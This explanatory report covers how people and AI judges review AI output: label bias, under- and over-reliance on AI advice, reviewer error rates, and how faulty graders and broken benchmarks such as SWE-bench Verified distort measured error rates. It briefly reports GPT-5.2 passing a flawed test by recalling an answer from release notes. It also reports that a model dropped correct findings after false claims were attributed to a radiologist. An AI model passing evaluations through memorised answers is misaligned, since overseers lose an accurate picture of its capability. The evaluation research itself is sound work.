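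Participants in these experiments chose between two different sets of predictions, so the experiments didn't test a label effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a closer test by Madhavan and Wiegmann, which found that people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts for identical error rates. This matters for people who check AI output all day, because their job is to look for its errors and they may rarely see a count of their own.

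### Preferring an algorithm's advice

People don't distrust algorithms in every situation. Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 study chose the model more often than the human forecaster when they had seen no results. They add that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general aversion to algorithms, which it never claimed to show.

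Logg and colleagues tested the label itself. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, when the true weight was 164), and let them revise their guess. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both statements were true, since the algorithm did nothing but take that average. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

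weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 0.45 of the way toward advice from "an algorithm" and 0.30 of the way toward advice from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 after the algorithm's advice and 149 after the human advice. The results were similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how much one stranger would like another on a date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

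The advice combined many people's guesses, and both groups gave it too little weight, so those who trusted the algorithm more were also more accurate. But the preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own, instead of someone else's. It also weakened among professionals who make forecasts regularly. They relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Both conditions apply to a specialist reviewer who compares an AI's answer with her own opinion.

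A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants helps reconcile these findings. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025), people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. If either condition isn't met, they tend to prefer a person. Many patients want a human doctor to look for skin cancer even when an AI is more accurate, because they feel a doctor will consider their particular circumstances, but few people feel that way about a forecast of share prices.

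Checking a sum or a chemical formula requires no personal treatment, so if the theory is correct, a reviewer's attitude to such output will depend mostly on how capable she thinks AI is. She may have formed that opinion from a system she tried two years ago. But the meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many other ways, so it can't prove that beliefs about AI's capability and the need for personal treatment cause the preference.

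### The same text under different labels

Recent experiments have used labels on whole texts. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 different styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models read pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the style, such as a sonnet or a Cockney monologue. Some saw no labels, some saw the correct ones, and some saw them swapped:

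| Labels | People who chose the AI's passage | Models that chose the AI's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the AI passage's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and by 34.3 among models. The 13.7 points can't all be attributed to a penalty for the AI label, because each pair also carried a human label that could attract readers. Compared with no labels, correct labels lowered the AI passages' share among people by 7.5 points, and swapped labels raised it by 6.2.

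The human label also named Queneau, a famous author, so people may have been impressed by his name rather than by human authorship in general. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar effect, but only with language models.

A choice between two literary passages has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether labels make people reject correct work. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, used a task that does have one. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. One comment argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to the tradition. People had written all the comments with help from AI, but each participant saw one of four labels, or none. The ratings of the fallacious comments,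 on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None stated | 2.40 |

The unsound comments deserved low ratings, but participants who believed a person had written them, with or without AI help, rated them much too highly. Those who believed an AI had written them were about as strict as those who saw no label. The sound comments got similar ratings under every label, so the "AI" label didn't turn people against good arguments. In a review, this pattern would raise the false acceptance rate for work labelled as human without raising the false rejection rate for work labelled as AI.

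If the experiment had included only the "Human" and "AI" labels, the gap of 0.8 points could have looked like prejudice against AI. The ratings from the group without a label show that the gap came from leniency towards people. But most readers would presumably assume that a person had written a comment on a news story, so it is unclear why saying so raised the ratings by almost a full point. Less careful reading may explain this, since participants who saw the two human-led labels finished about three minutes sooner than the others, who took 28 minutes on average. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

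### Liking, trust and accuracy

Many label experiments measure people's opinions of a text or its author, not whether they judge the text correctly. Haverals and Martin cite studies in which readers found identical articles less meaningful and trustworthy, and listeners found the same music less moving, when the work was labeled as machine-made. In Nahar and colleagues' study, participants trusted the commenter more when they saw one of the two human-led labels. A reviewer can have a low opinion of an author and still mark the answer correctly.

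An experiment suggests that doctors' accuracy can stay the same however medical advice is labelled. Roy and colleagues describe a study by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians received advice written by people, some of which the researchers labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate, whichever label it carried. If they had been suspicious of AI, they should have been misled less often by wrong advice labelled as AI.

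Roy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively. The experiment shows that doctors can accept a great deal of wrong advice while knowing that it comes from an AI, but it didn't test the effect of the label, because it had no comparison with advice from a person.

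Reviewers of scientific proposals also showed no sign of marking AI work down. For *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), human researchers and three language models wrote one-page plans for the same eight projects. Four senior physicists scored all 32 plans without knowing who had written them. They gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51.

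The physicists guessed who had written each plan before they scored it, so they had authorship in mind. Even so, equal scores don't prove that they were impartial. If the AI plans were better, the physicists may have marked down the ones they suspected were AI-written. Ruling this out would have required showing the same plan under both labels.

### When the reviewer is a language model

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's work, and the evidence on how labels affect these automatic reviewers is contradictory. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the models were two and a half times as biased as people. The bias persisted, at 25.8 points, when 14 models judged stories written by all 14. In Nahar and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave comments much the same ratings under every label.

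The type of task may explain the difference. The comments had faults that a model could find in the text, while the choice between two versions of a sonnet left more room for the label to influence the verdict. The models in the literary experiment also saw a human label and an AI label side by side. But the two experiments mostly used different models, so other explanations are possible.

Models can also give AI work higher scores than human work when they see no label. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro score the 32 physics plans. Both gave the AI plans about one point more than the human ones, and both correctly identified the author of every plan. The higher scores may reflect a bias towards the style of AI writing, or real strengths that the physicists missed.

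A model's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how it will act. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms from 1 to 100. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One forecaster had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the expert and the algorithm were each the better forecaster in half of the trials. An unbiased model would have bet on each about equally often. The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was predicting students' results. For heart disease, where the preference was weakest, they chose the algorithm in 53%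 of trials and the doctor in 35%.

Roy and colleagues found what looks like the opposite bias in a small pilot with medical images. After an AI model had answered a question correctly, they gave it a false finding. The strongest model abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding came in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The two findings also differed in format, and the model had to request the tool's, so the researchers don't claim the label caused the difference.

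A company can test its automatic reviewer more easily than it can test its staff. A model can judge the same answer under both labels in separate conversations, with no memory of its first verdict. A person would remember hers, so researchers have to compare different people. If the model's verdicts are stable when the label stays the same, the company can tell exactly which answers the label affected.

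### When the label is useful evidence

A reviewer who judges work differently because it is labeled "AI" isn't always making a mistake. In *Human Trust in AI* (2026), a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch argues that people should rely on an AI when evidence about the system supports doing so, and that neither accepting nor rejecting its output is therefore irrational in itself. For a reviewer, the main question is how much of the output she can check.

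If a reviewer can check everything, the label "AI" should make no difference to her verdict. Suppose an accountant receives the total of a column of 20 figures from a colleague or an AI. Once she has added up the figures correctly herself, she knows whether the total is right. If she still rejects a correct total because it came from an AI, she has made a false rejection. She can reasonably use the label to decide how carefully to check, as long as she bases her verdict on the check.

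If she can't check everything, the source's record is evidence. Suppose a magazine editor receives a quotation from a letter in a distant archive. She knows that her human researchers get 3% of such quotations wrong and that the AI she uses gets 12% wrong. She can't see the letter, but she can look for signs of error, such as a wrong date or a phrase that nobody used at the time. The better her check is at catching errors, the less the label should matter. If she never rejects a correct quotation, the risk that a quotation is wrong after passing her check is:

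| Share of wrong quotations her check catches | Risk if from a researcher | Risk if from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a check that catches half of the errors, she has good reason to print the researcher's quotation but ask for a photograph of the letter the AI quoted. This would be a label effect, since the two quotations could be identical, but it would not be prejudice. If the AI had the better record, she should be more suspicious of her researchers than of the AI.

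This argument depends on a particular system's record at a particular task. The word "AI" alone is much weaker evidence, because it covers systems with very different error rates. Many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had just watched the model outperform them, which is better evidence than a label, and they still bet on the worse forecaster. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the comment contained everything needed to spot the fallacy, so the label should have made no difference.

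The literary experiment is harder to judge. Some literary scholars hold that a text's meaning depends partly on who wrote it and why, and a reader who agrees can reasonably value the same sonnet differently after learning that a machine wrote it. But Haverals and Martin asked which passage better matched a style, and authorship seems much less relevant to that question.

People may also object to AI on principle. Irlenbusch notes that resistance to AI can express concerns about dignity or human agency. A funeral director might refuse to send a condolence letter written by an AI even if every sentence is appropriate. A review form should let him record this as an objection to AI authorship, so that nobody counts it as an error in the letter.

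### Hiding the author

The obvious remedy for an unjustified label effect is *blind review*, in which reviewers don't learn who or what produced the work. But removing the label achieves little if a company's reviewers know their job is to check AI output. The company would also have to mix in human work, as METR did when it tested the software maintainers.

Even then, reviewers may recognise AI work by its style. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues gave every physics plan the same template and had ChatGPT correct the spelling and grammar of the human ones. The four physicists still identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, with individual overall accuracy ranging from 59% to 88%. They suspected an AI when a plan looked "too clean", cited no papers or had a timetable in round numbers. They took specialist slang and the word "we" as signs of a person. But they often disagreed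 about what a feature meant, and one physicist guessed "AI" only because they had already picked two humans.

At these recognition rates, blind review would remove only about half of a label effect. Suppose reviewers take 0.4 points off any plan they believe an AI wrote. With correct labels, every AI plan loses 0.4 points and the human plans lose nothing. Without labels, reviewers attribute 79% of the AI plans to an AI, but also 28% of the human plans, whose writers lose points for writing like a machine. The AI plans then lose 0.32 points on average and the human plans 0.11, which leaves an unfair gap of about 0.2 points.

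Some of the features that reveal AI authorship are real faults, such as missing citations or an unrealistic timetable. A reviewer who marks a plan down for these isn't showing a label effect, because the plan deserves a lower score whoever wrote it. Polished prose and a tidy structure can also reveal AI authorship, but they aren't faults, and a marking scheme that lists what counts as an error makes it harder to penalise them.

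Blind review also hides the source's record, which the magazine editor needs. One solution is for her to review in two steps. She first judges each quotation without knowing its source and writes down any errors she finds. She then learns the source and decides whether the quotation needs further evidence, but she can't change her first verdict unless she finds a new error. Because the first verdicts record what she could detect from the text alone, her later requests for evidence show how much weight she gives to the source. If she asks for more evidence from the AI than its record justifies, the magazine can see and correct this.

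## How often reviewers reject correct AI output

In the experiments that allow at least a rough estimate, reviewers rejected about 10% to 33% of correct AI output and accepted wrong output at least as often. Which mistake does more damage depends partly on how much of the output is wrong.

### Checking emissions figures

The largest of these experiments is the one by Beck and colleagues with emissions figures. Besides 82% of the spelling errors and 31% of the errors that broke the annotation rules, the workers caught about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. We can estimate the overall rates from this if we assume that the four wrong figures in a worker's score were one spelling error, one wrong year, one wrong category and one broken rule. The average detection rate was then:

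(82 + 77 + 77 + 31) / 4 ≈ 67%

That makes the false acceptance rate about 33%. The workers judged about 67% of the seven scored figures correctly, or 4.7. If they rejected 2.7 of the four wrong figures, they accepted only 2.0 of the three correct ones, so they also rejected about a third of those.

Most of these false rejections came from the BlackBerry table, where 79% of the workers rejected the correct figure. Without that table, the false rejection rate falls to about 10%, by a rough estimate. A single hard item can therefore triple the rate in a short test, so the result depends heavily on which items the researchers choose.

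Beck and colleagues also tested whether early errors make people suspicious. Before the seven scored figures, half of the workers saw three correct figures and the other half saw three wrong ones. This made almost no difference to how they judged the rest. Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, had found that people lost confidence in a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. The findings may differ because Dietvorst's participants saw the true results, while the workers presumably learned of the early errors only if they spotted them.

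Offering a bonus didn't make workers more accurate either. The workers earned £1.95 for the task, and half of them could win another £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, but more effort also can't replace missing knowledge. Workers who took longer caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

Requiring workers to type in the right value had a clearer effect, reducing false rejections but increasing false acceptances. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the rejected ones. A company whose AI is rarely wrong might prefer to keep this requirement, because most of the rejections it prevents would be mistakes.

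The workers' attitude to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics were more accurate. More than half of the workers had not answered the survey about AI, and they performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. A company that recruits online workers in the usual way may therefore get reviewers who accept too much AI output. Beck and colleagues add that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may overlook errors when they evaluate their own systems. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may simply have been more careful people.

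### When scepticism pays

The sceptics did better in a test where 57% of the scored figures were wrong. Few companies would use an AI that bad. A reviewer's accuracy depends on the share of wrong outputs, w:

accuracy = (1 − w) × (1 − false rejection rate) + w × (1 − false acceptance rate)

Suppose a sceptical reviewer rejects 30% of correct outputs and accepts 35% of wrong ones, while a trusting reviewer rejects 20% of correct outputs and accepts 50% of wrong ones. Their accuracy would be:

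| Share of outputs that are wrong | Sceptical reviewer | Trusting reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 67% | 63% |
| 40% | 68% | 68% |
| 20% | 69% | 74% |
| 5% | 70% | 79% |

The sceptic makes 10 more mistakes than the trusting reviewer for every 100 correct outputs, but 15 fewer for every 100 wrong ones. The two are equally accurate when 40% of the outputs are wrong, and the trusting reviewer is more accurate when the share is lower.

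Accuracy gives both mistakes equal weight, but they are seldom equally bad. If the reviewers check 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, the sceptic catches about 8 more errors than the trusting reviewer but rejects 95 more correct outputs. She is still the better choice if a missed error does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false rejection. A missed error may well be that much worse when the output is a drug dose, but this is unlikely for a product description.

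This comparison assumes that each reviewer keeps the same habits when errors become rare. The assumption has some support, because the workers who saw three wrong figures in a row hardly changed their habits. But three is a short run, and someone who has seen hundreds of correct outputs may relax, and would then reject fewer correct outputs and miss more errors.

### Experts who judged teaching videos

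*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake among people who knew the work better. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were at least two points off. They had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

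The experts disagreed with 10% of the 80 correct scores, which is their false rejection rate. They disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors, so their false acceptance rate was 56%. They noticed undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%), and caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off.

Some of the experts who rejected a "correct" score may have been right. Dong and colleagues counted an AI score as correct if it was within one point of a reference score. One researcher had set the reference score after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. The experts had agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, so a score was often open to reasonable disagreement.

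A majority vote of the experts would also have been an unreliable reference. One video on cell division wrongly placed DNA copying in a phase called Prophase I; it happens earlier. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. If the researchers had treated the experts' view as the truth, they would have marked the AI's correct criticism as an error.

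About a quarter of the scores in this test were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, the same experts would have handled about 88% of the scores correctly, compared with 95% if they had accepted every score unread. In 1,000 scores, they would have caught 22 errors and rejected 95 correct scores. Their review would still have been worthwhile if catching one error mattered more than avoiding about four false rejections. This is likely if a rejection only leads to a second look, but less likely if it means redoing the work.

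When the experts disagreed with the AI, they also seldom changed their own scores. They did so in 17% of cases where the AI was correct and 21% of cases with a planted error. Even so, on the items that the researchers had not altered, the average gap between the experts' scores and the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because nobody scored the videos a second time without the AI.

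### Giving AI advice too little weight

People can also undervalue correct advice without rejecting it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, additional information that the AI didn't have, or both. The additional information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The researchers attribute the predictions' lack of benefit to radiologists giving them too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

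Bayes' rule shows how the first error can turn into a false rejection. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then predicts pneumonia, and it makes this prediction nine times as often for patients who have the disease as for those who don't. The odds should rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. A reviewer who underweights the prediction behaves as if its strength were lower:

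new odds = old odds × strengthᵇ

b is 1 for someone who gives the prediction its full weight and less than 1 for someone who underweights it. If b is 0.5, the radiologist multiplies her odds by 3 instead of 9 and ends up at 3 to 4, or 43%. She still thinks pneumonia is less likely than not, so she rejects a prediction she should have accepted.

The second error can make her too confident. If she and the AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same faint shadow on the X-ray, its agreement adds little new evidence. But if she treats that agreement as independent evidence, she will become much more confident.

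People who give AI advice too little weight do not necessarily distrust AI. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments gave even less weight to advice from people, and a radiologist might likewise undervalue a colleague's opinion.

Before today's AI, computer programs marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Nishikawa and colleagues found that radiologists often ignored marks that correctly pointed to a cancer. This is easier to understand if most marks are false. Suppose 5 of 1,000 women have cancer, and a program marks all five cancers but also puts one false mark on every woman's mammogram. A radiologist will then see 200 false marks for every correct one. Screening programmes that use AI can also lose correct warnings if the doctors who discuss a flagged mammogram decide not to call the woman back.

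In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured how people change their minds after hearing from an AI. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and the participant could revise the estimate. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. The participants were right 61.8% of the time before its advice and 66.2% afterwards, so they gained less than a third of the accuracy they would have gained by always following it.

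Half of the participants learned that the AI said "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and about 30% of those who were not. This advice is therefore 0.83 / 0.30, or about 2.8, times as likely when it is true. The participants' average estimates can be compared with those that Bayes' rule would give:

| Estimate before the AI said "over 21" | Participants' estimate afterwards | Estimate by Bayes' rule |
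|---|---|---|
| About 45% | About 53% | 69% |
| About 2.5% | About 32% | 7% |

People who were unsure changed their estimates much too little. Those who were almost certain that the person was under 21 changed theirs more than Bayes' rule implies, but on average they still didn't accept the AI's answer. Their large change may have been sensible, because the rule treats the confidence in a first estimate as justified, and people who were right only 62% of the time had little reason to be nearly certain. The calculation also assumes that the AI and the participants made independent mistakes, although some faces probably misled both.

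Telling participants how accurate the AI was made no significant difference to their own accuracy. Even those who had read that it was right about 76% of the time estimated its accuracy at 68% on average at the end. Publishing a good system's error rate may therefore do little to make a company's reviewers trust it.

### Accepting wrong advice

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology study with Agarwal and colleagues, describes his field as "stuck between distrust and dependence", according to RSNA. In 2025, he and the physician Eric Topol proposed that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles instead of working on the same task.

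The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows both problems in the same people. Roy and colleagues report that 12 of the AI's 40 suggestions were wrong. Subtracting the radiologists' shares of correct ratings from 100% shows how often they made each kind of mistake:

| Radiologists | Gave a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion | Gave a wrong rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
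| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

The first column of percentages is a false rejection rate, because anyone who gave a wrong rating must have rejected the correct suggestion. The second column is an upper limit on the false acceptance rate, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose a different wrong rating.

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The inexperienced radiologists were right in about 62% of cases and the very experienced ones in about 71%. The inexperienced group therefore did worse than if they had copied the AI, and they also accepted many of its mistakes. Telling them to trust it more would have reduced their false rejections but increased their false acceptances, and telling them to trust it less would have done the opposite. The experienced radiologists made fewer mistakes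 of both kinds, presumably because they were better at telling which suggestions were right.

Not every false acceptance is due to automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, first without AI and then with it. They focused on diagnoses that the AI nearly always got wrong, for which the clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without the AI and 50% of the time after seeing its predictions. The clinicians were therefore wrong 50% of the time with the AI, but its misleading predictions account for only 12 percentage points of that, because they were wrong 38% of the time without it.

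Jabbour and colleagues also tried hiding these predictions from some clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. This restored part of the lost accuracy. But these clinicians left more conditions untreated than they had without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their work. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although the researchers had told them not to infer anything from it.

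*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, describes a 2026 preprint that found much larger effects. The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurological intensive care, along with AI advice. When the researchers deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made that choice in 49.4% of the affected decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians noticed the manipulation. Physicians still avoided the harmful choice about half the time, so many of them must have rejected bad advice without suspecting tampering. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and advice designed to mislead may be more persuasive than an ordinary AI error.

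People can also adopt an AI's biases. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI systems, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. Participants showed little bias when they chose without AI. When the system was severely biased, their choices matched its picks about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). This shows how closely people can follow an AI when they have no strong view of their own, but it isn't a false acceptance rate, because some of those picks may have been reasonable.

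An average across all reviewers can hide large differences between them. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of the older mammography programs. Computer marks raised the share of cancers found by the least skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most skilled. A skilled reader finds more cancers on her own, so she can miss more if she starts to treat unmarked spots as safe. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore give its best readers a tool that makes them worse at finding cancer.

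### Rejections that nobody checks

In many jobs, reviewers find out whether advice was right only if they followed it, so they may not correct their habits with experience. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan analyse this mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* Their example is a doctor who decides, with a machine's advice, whether a patient needs a biopsy. Only the biopsy result can show her whether the machine was right, so she learns nothing if she doesn't order one.

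Suppose an AI recommends biopsies for 100 patients, 60 of whom have cancer. A doctor agrees in 50 cases, and the biopsies find 40 cancers. She dismisses the other 50 recommendations, including 20 for patients who have cancer. Her false rejection rate is 20 / 60, or 33%. But her records show only 50 biopsies and 40 cancers, and they would look the same if none of the patients she dismissed had cancer. She may conclude that the AI is good when she agrees with it and that she is right to overrule it otherwise.

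In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, such a doctor may never settle whether the machine is better than she is. She keeps overruling it, though she doesn't ignore it completely. This can happen without any dislike of machines, even though it looks like algorithm aversion. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* quotes de Véricourt as saying that mistrust may not be the only reason people override algorithms. In the model, the doctor can also make the opposite mistake and come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. The results are mathematical, so they show what could happen but not how often.

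Early bad luck can make the problem permanent. Suppose 1,000 reviewers start using an AI that is right 70% of the time, and each gives up on it if its first three answers are wrong. About 27 of them (0.3³, or 2.7%) will reject everything from then on and never see that the AI is usually right. Someone who trusts a bad AI keeps following its advice and can learn from the results, as long as the errors in accepted work are eventually discovered. One-sided feedback therefore corrects misplaced trust more easily than misplaced distrust.

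Some false rejections in medicine become apparent later. A patient whose doctor rejected an AI's recommendation for a biopsy may return a year later with a larger tumour, though by then the doctor may not remember what the AI recommended. An editor who deletes a correct sentence will probably never learn of the mistake.

The obvious remedy is to recheck a random sample of rejections. If a colleague reread 10 of the 50 scans that the doctor had dismissed, about four would come from patients with cancer, and finding even two or three of those would be a clear warning. The colleague shouldn't know the first verdict, because it could influence her own. She also needs a better way to find the truth than the first reviewer had. For the BlackBerry figure, that would mean asking an accountant who knew the rule rather than another online worker.

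## How faulty grading distorts a model's measured error rate

An AI system's measured error rate is the share of its outputs that a grader rejects, whether the grader is a person, an answer key or another AI system. It includes correct outputs the grader rejects and leaves out wrong ones the grader accepts. If we know how often the grader makes each mistake, we can work out how far the measured rate is from the true one.

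### The measured error rate

Let e be the true error rate, f the false rejection rate and d the detection rate. The grader rejects a share f of the correct outputs, which make up 1 − e of the total, and a share d of the wrong ones, which make up e. The measured error rate m is therefore:

m = (1 − e) × f + e × d

The teaching experts who checked an AI judge's scores for Dong and colleagues had a false rejection rate of 10% and a detection rate of 44%. If such graders check a system that is wrong 5% of the time, they reject 9.5% of its outputs by mistake and 2.2% with good reason. The measured error rate is 11.7%, and 81% of the rejected outputs are correct. Other true error rates give these results:

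| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of rejected outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27.0% | 19% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 48% |
| 15% | 15.1% | 56% |
| 5% | 11.7% | 81% |
| 1% | 10.3% | 96% |

These graders overstate a system's error rate when the true rate is below about 15% and understate it when the true rate is higher. At about 15%, their two kinds of mistake cancel out. Even a perfect system would have a measured error rate of 10%, because the graders reject that share of correct output. As a system improves, a larger share of its recorded errors are correct outputs that the graders rejected.

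Faulty grading also makes improvement harder to detect. Each extra point of true error adds only d − f, or 0.34 points, to the measured rate. Suppose a company replaces a system that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time. The new system makes 80% fewer errors, but the measured rate falls only from 11.7% to 10.3%. If the company tests each system on 1,000 outputs, chance will typically move the measured difference by about 1.4 points, which is as large as the difference. With a perfect grader, the difference would be 4 points, and chance would typically move it by less than 1 point.

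### Working back to the true rate

Solving the formula for e gives:

e = (m − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan-Gladen correction* and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For a measured rate of 11.7%, it gives 1.7 / 34, or 5%, the true rate.

The correction works badly when errors are rare, because it subtracts two numbers that are almost equal. If the company takes f to be 8% instead of 10%, the formula gives a true error rate of about 10%. If it takes f to be 12%, the formula gives about −1%, which is impossible. Mistakes about d matter less here. Taking d as 34% would give 7%, and taking it as 54% would give 4%.

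Measuring the graders' false rejection rate, f, accurately enough takes many outputs that the company knows to be correct. If graders reject 10 of 100 such outputs, f could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. Narrowing this range to between 9% and 11% would take about 3,500 known-correct outputs. Even then, the model's true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

The formula also fails when a grader's verdicts contain no information, because d then equals f and the formula divides by zero. The usual peer reviewers in the checklist study came close to this, with d at 19% and f at 20%.

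The correction also assumes that f and d are the same for the tested system's outputs as for the outputs used to measure them. A new model's mistakes may be subtler than an old one's, which would lower d. The new model's correct answers may also look less familiar to the grader, which would raise f.

### Programming tests that reject working code

An answer key can have a false rejection rate too. OpenAI built the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove tests that reject correct solutions. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faulty problems remained.

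Of the 500 problems, the audit covered 138 that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. One test, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, so it crashes and fails any correct solution that has no function of that name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. Both faults penalise a model that followed the description exactly. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

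The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed only these 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the top model's failures could have come from faults in the benchmark.

This way of choosing problems probably also misses tests that are too lenient, since o3 would usually have passed them. The maintainers who reviewed AI code for METR would have rejected about half of the changes that passed this benchmark's tests, so the tests wrongly accept some changes as well as wrongly rejecting others.

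A model can pass a faulty test because it has already seen the answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A better programmer who had never seen those notes would probably have failed the test.

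OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but then found similar faults in it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before seeing the automatic analysis, and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

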